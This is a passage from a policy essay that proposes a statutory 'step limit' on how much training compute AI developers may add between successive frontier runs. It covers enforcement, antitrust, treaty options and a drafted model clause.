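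The federal texts are looser. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on their cyber abilities. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing of model development or release.

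The arrangement has been less voluntary in practice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, according to Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The detailed framework was still unpublished in September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules.

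The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on September 29, creates no legal duties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models during training, have an internal team and an outside auditor check the controls, and report to an independent board committee. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. An outside auditor who already checks a company's controls during training could also check the ratio of a run's compute to that of the previous run.

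The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes well beyond a step limit. Reason described it in a November article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. By then Casar was saying that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

### Who may stop the next run

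Amodei's November essay proposed five principles for legislation. Under one of them, Parekh explains, government agencies or testers they license would examine frontier models, and the government would gain the power to block a training run inside the company as well as a release. Amodei once suggested capping research compute, but he now prefers blocking models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security, because that rewards a company for making its models safer. Parekh calls the combination close to a license to train.

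Amodei's proposal doesn't limit the ratio of compute between successive training runs, so it lacks a rule for when an agency should examine a model. The agency needs one because it can't measure a model's capability until the model exists. A step limit would require the agency to examine a model at every threefold increase in compute, before training went further.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with developers raising the limits only as safeguards prove effective. Parekh points out that they didn't specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

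AI Futures Project points out that an agency that can stop training can also abuse that power, and that a judgment about risk leaves more room for malice than a numerical limit. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for similar reasons. Under the EA Forum post's proposal, the regulator could not assess a model's politics and would have to follow a fixed schedule, and its staff would have to sell investments that could bias them.

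The law must also specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Automatic approval could let dangerous models through because the agency is understaffed, while automatic refusal would let the agency impose a pause without giving reasons. The safer choice is to keep training on hold but let the developer ask a court to order a prompt decision.

### Exceptions, penalties and revision

The simplest exemption is for small runs, but a threshold fixed in raw operations gets riskier every year. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in two years a run of 10²⁵ operations will achieve what a run of 9×10²⁵ achieves today. The threshold should therefore be set in effective compute.

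Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests that company policies include a speed limit, under which a developer works out how fast it can safely advance and commits not to go faster. The developer could break the commitment if keeping it would mean falling behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". This exception is reasonable for a company acting alone, but if two rivals each think the other is less cautious, both can claim it and neither is bound by the limit. A statute doesn't need the exception for domestic rivals, because they face the same rule. For foreign rivals, the government should decide whether to relax the limit.

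To deter cheating, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught has to exceed what the developer gains. By the earlier estimates, avoiding a 1.8-month delay could be worth between $0.9 billion and $3.4 billion in a quarter to a company of Anthropic's size. If inspectors would catch a hidden run 30% of the time, the fine would have to be at least $3 billion to $11 billion. The EU AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover would be about $2 billion for such a company. A ban on using or selling the illegal model would take away most of the gain, so the fine could be smaller.

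Any number in a statute will need revision. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law covers them, how easily they can tell, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are good tests for a step limit too. But the department can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to pass them. An agency overseeing a step limit should be able to tighten the ratio quickly when a new training method appears, and should have to publish evidence before loosening it.

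### From national law to a treaty

In a treaty, the choice of baseline affects the balance of power between countries. If each country's limit depends on its own largest run, the leading country keeps its lead, and its rival has little reason to sign. If the limit depends on the world's largest run, the leader gives up part of its advantage. Under the combined rule, negotiators could bargain over the share of the frontier that a follower may reach in one step.

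The most detailed draft treaty on AI development sets a ceiling on training compute rather than a step limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers the race to superintelligence an extinction risk, published it in November 2025 with article-by-article commentary. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one five-hundredth of the estimated training compute of Grok 4, and hold off superintelligence until someone can develop it safely. Countries would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. The treaty would also restrict research that advances progress toward superintelligence, because better algorithms would otherwise make the ceiling less effective over time. MIRI concedes that the treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

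A step limit would be easier to sign than a pause, because development continues, but harder to verify. Existing cooperation falls far short of either. The White House has agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The AI Futures Project recommends starting with domestic rules and tightening or relaxing them in response to what China does. A step limit suits that approach, since a country can write into its own law that the maximum ratio falls from four to three once a rival adopts the same limit.

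### The antitrust problem

Developers could agree on a ratio among themselves without legislation, as Pachocki's call for common limits suggests. In the United States, this could violate antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output. A promise not to train larger models could look like such an agreement.

On September 18, subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had made an illegal agreement through their leaders' public support for a slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. These are only allegations, but a signed agreement with a numerical limit would give plaintiffs much better evidence than speeches do. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety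 work need not wait for one.

For *AI & Antitrust*, published in November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about an exemption. Most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could explain how companies may share test results or agree on a way to measure effective compute. It would do less to protect an agreement on the ratio itself, because private plaintiffs could still sue. The Supreme Court also held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940) that officials' tacit approval did not make a price-fixing scheme lawful, so companies need to be careful in the regular meetings on safety standards that they promised in the White House Accord.

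A company avoids the problem if it adopts a limit independently, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind once did with their testing intervals. A promise to follow a limit only if named rivals do the same is closer to an agreement. A statute is the cleanest solution, because companies can obey the same law without agreeing with each other to do so. US law also generally protects their right to lobby for it together.

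### A model clause

The following text combines the choices above.

1. A developer shall not train a model beyond three times its baseline without approval. It shall test a checkpoint at about 1.7 times the baseline before continuing.
2. The baseline is the effective compute of the developer's most capable approved model or checkpoint. A developer may instead use one twelfth of the effective compute of the industry's most capable approved model.
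3. Effective compute includes pretraining, post-training, synthetic data and any earlier model on which the developer built. The agency publishes the method of calculation. A rise of seven points on the agency's capability index also requires approval before further training.
4. To obtain approval, the developer gives an accredited evaluator full access to the model for at least 30 days. The agency decides within 10 more days and gives written reasons. It shall refuse if the model crosses a danger threshold that the agency published before the run and the required safeguards do not work. Training stays on hold until the agency decides, and the developer may ask a court to order a decision.
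5. Models below one hundredth of the effective compute of the industry's most capable approved model are exempt.
6. A developer that breaks the limit shall not use, sell or build on the model, and shall pay up to 10% of its annual revenue.
7. The agency reviews the ratio every year. It may lower the ratio at once, but shall publish its evidence 90 days before raising it. If the legislature ends the limit, the ratio is six for the first year.

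The one-twelfth figure in paragraph 2 lets a newcomer reach a quarter of the frontier, as in the combined rule. Approved checkpoints count as baselines, so a developer doesn't need a separate run for every step. A developer training a model with 15 times its baseline, about a year's growth in effective compute, would stop at 3 and 9 times the baseline and wait up to 40 days each time.

Paragraph 3 would cause the most litigation, because a 1% error in the ratio of excess losses changes the estimated step by 22%. A developer that planned for exactly threefold could end up in court over how the curve was fitted, so one that wanted to be sure of staying within the limit would have to plan for about 2.5-fold.

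The clause also does little to limit the computing a model uses when answering questions. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that rules aimed at pretraining scale may become less effective as companies turn to reasoning at inference time. Paragraph 3 covers post-training, but a developer could still give an approved model a hundred times more computing per question without seeking further approval. The agency could limit each approval to the computing budget the evaluator used in the tests, although it would then have to monitor how the developer runs the model.

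Paragraph 4 gives the agency narrow grounds for refusal, to prevent political abuse. If a model shows a danger for which the agency never wrote a threshold, the agency has to let training continue. Broader grounds would fix this but bring back the risk of arbitrary decisions. A compromise would be to give the agency an emergency power to refuse for 60 days on any serious safety ground. A court could review the refusal, and only the legislature could extend it.

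Finally, a developer could move its training to a country without a limit. The EA Forum post relies on access to the American market to prevent this, citing drug companies that abandon a drug if US regulators won't approve it. Losing that access would deter a company that wants to sell its models, but it wouldn't deter a developer that trains a model abroad and keeps it there for its own research.
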